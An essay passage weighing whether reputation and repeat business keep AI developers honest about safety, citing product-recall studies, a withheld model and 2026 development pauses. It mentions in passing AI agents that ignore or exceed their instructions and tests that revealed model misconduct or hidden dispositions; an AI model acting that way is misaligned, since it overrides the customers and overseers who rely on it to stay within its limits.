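The best argument that AI markets stay honest without liability or verifiability starts from what businesses want to buy. A bank will not give an agent access to its accounts if the agent might ignore instructions, so the most valuable uses of AI are also the ones that require the most control. Large customers sign long contracts and talk to each other. A developer with a good reputation and high margins has many profitable years to lose, and this is when repeat business keeps a seller honest and fear of a breakdown is strongest. The developer doesn't have to know which customers can judge safety, as long as a public failure would frighten them all.

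Evidence from other industries partly supports this. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman studied recalls of cars and medicines, and estimated that companies lost far more in market value than the direct cost of the recall. But George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the evidence in 1988 and found little sign of such losses for car recalls. On this view, GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example from AI, because OpenAI withheld it before any buyer or court could react.

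Opponents accept most of this but deny that it applies to the most important safety work. Customers reward control they can observe, but they don't pay developers to discover a disposition that has never affected them, and many don't pay to protect strangers. The pauses of July to September mostly followed breaches or tests that had already revealed misconduct, so they don't show how much developers spend looking for faults that have shown no signs.

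The race between developers can also weaken the incentive for honesty that comes from repeat custom. That incentive works when a seller expects to gain more from future sales than from cheating today. A developer that believes the next model will decide who leads the industry may expect few future sales unless it releases first. It would then have a commercial reason to risk cheating, because a few months' lead would be worth more to it than a good reputation. Anthropic's revised pledge makes a pause depend on having such a lead.

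The two sides disagree mainly about how often a dangerous fault also makes the product worse for customers. When it does, as with an agent that exceeds its instructions, developers have commercial reasons to fix it, and some have paid to do so. No pause or shelved release in 2026 clearly involved a fault that customers would never have noticed and nobody could have sued over.
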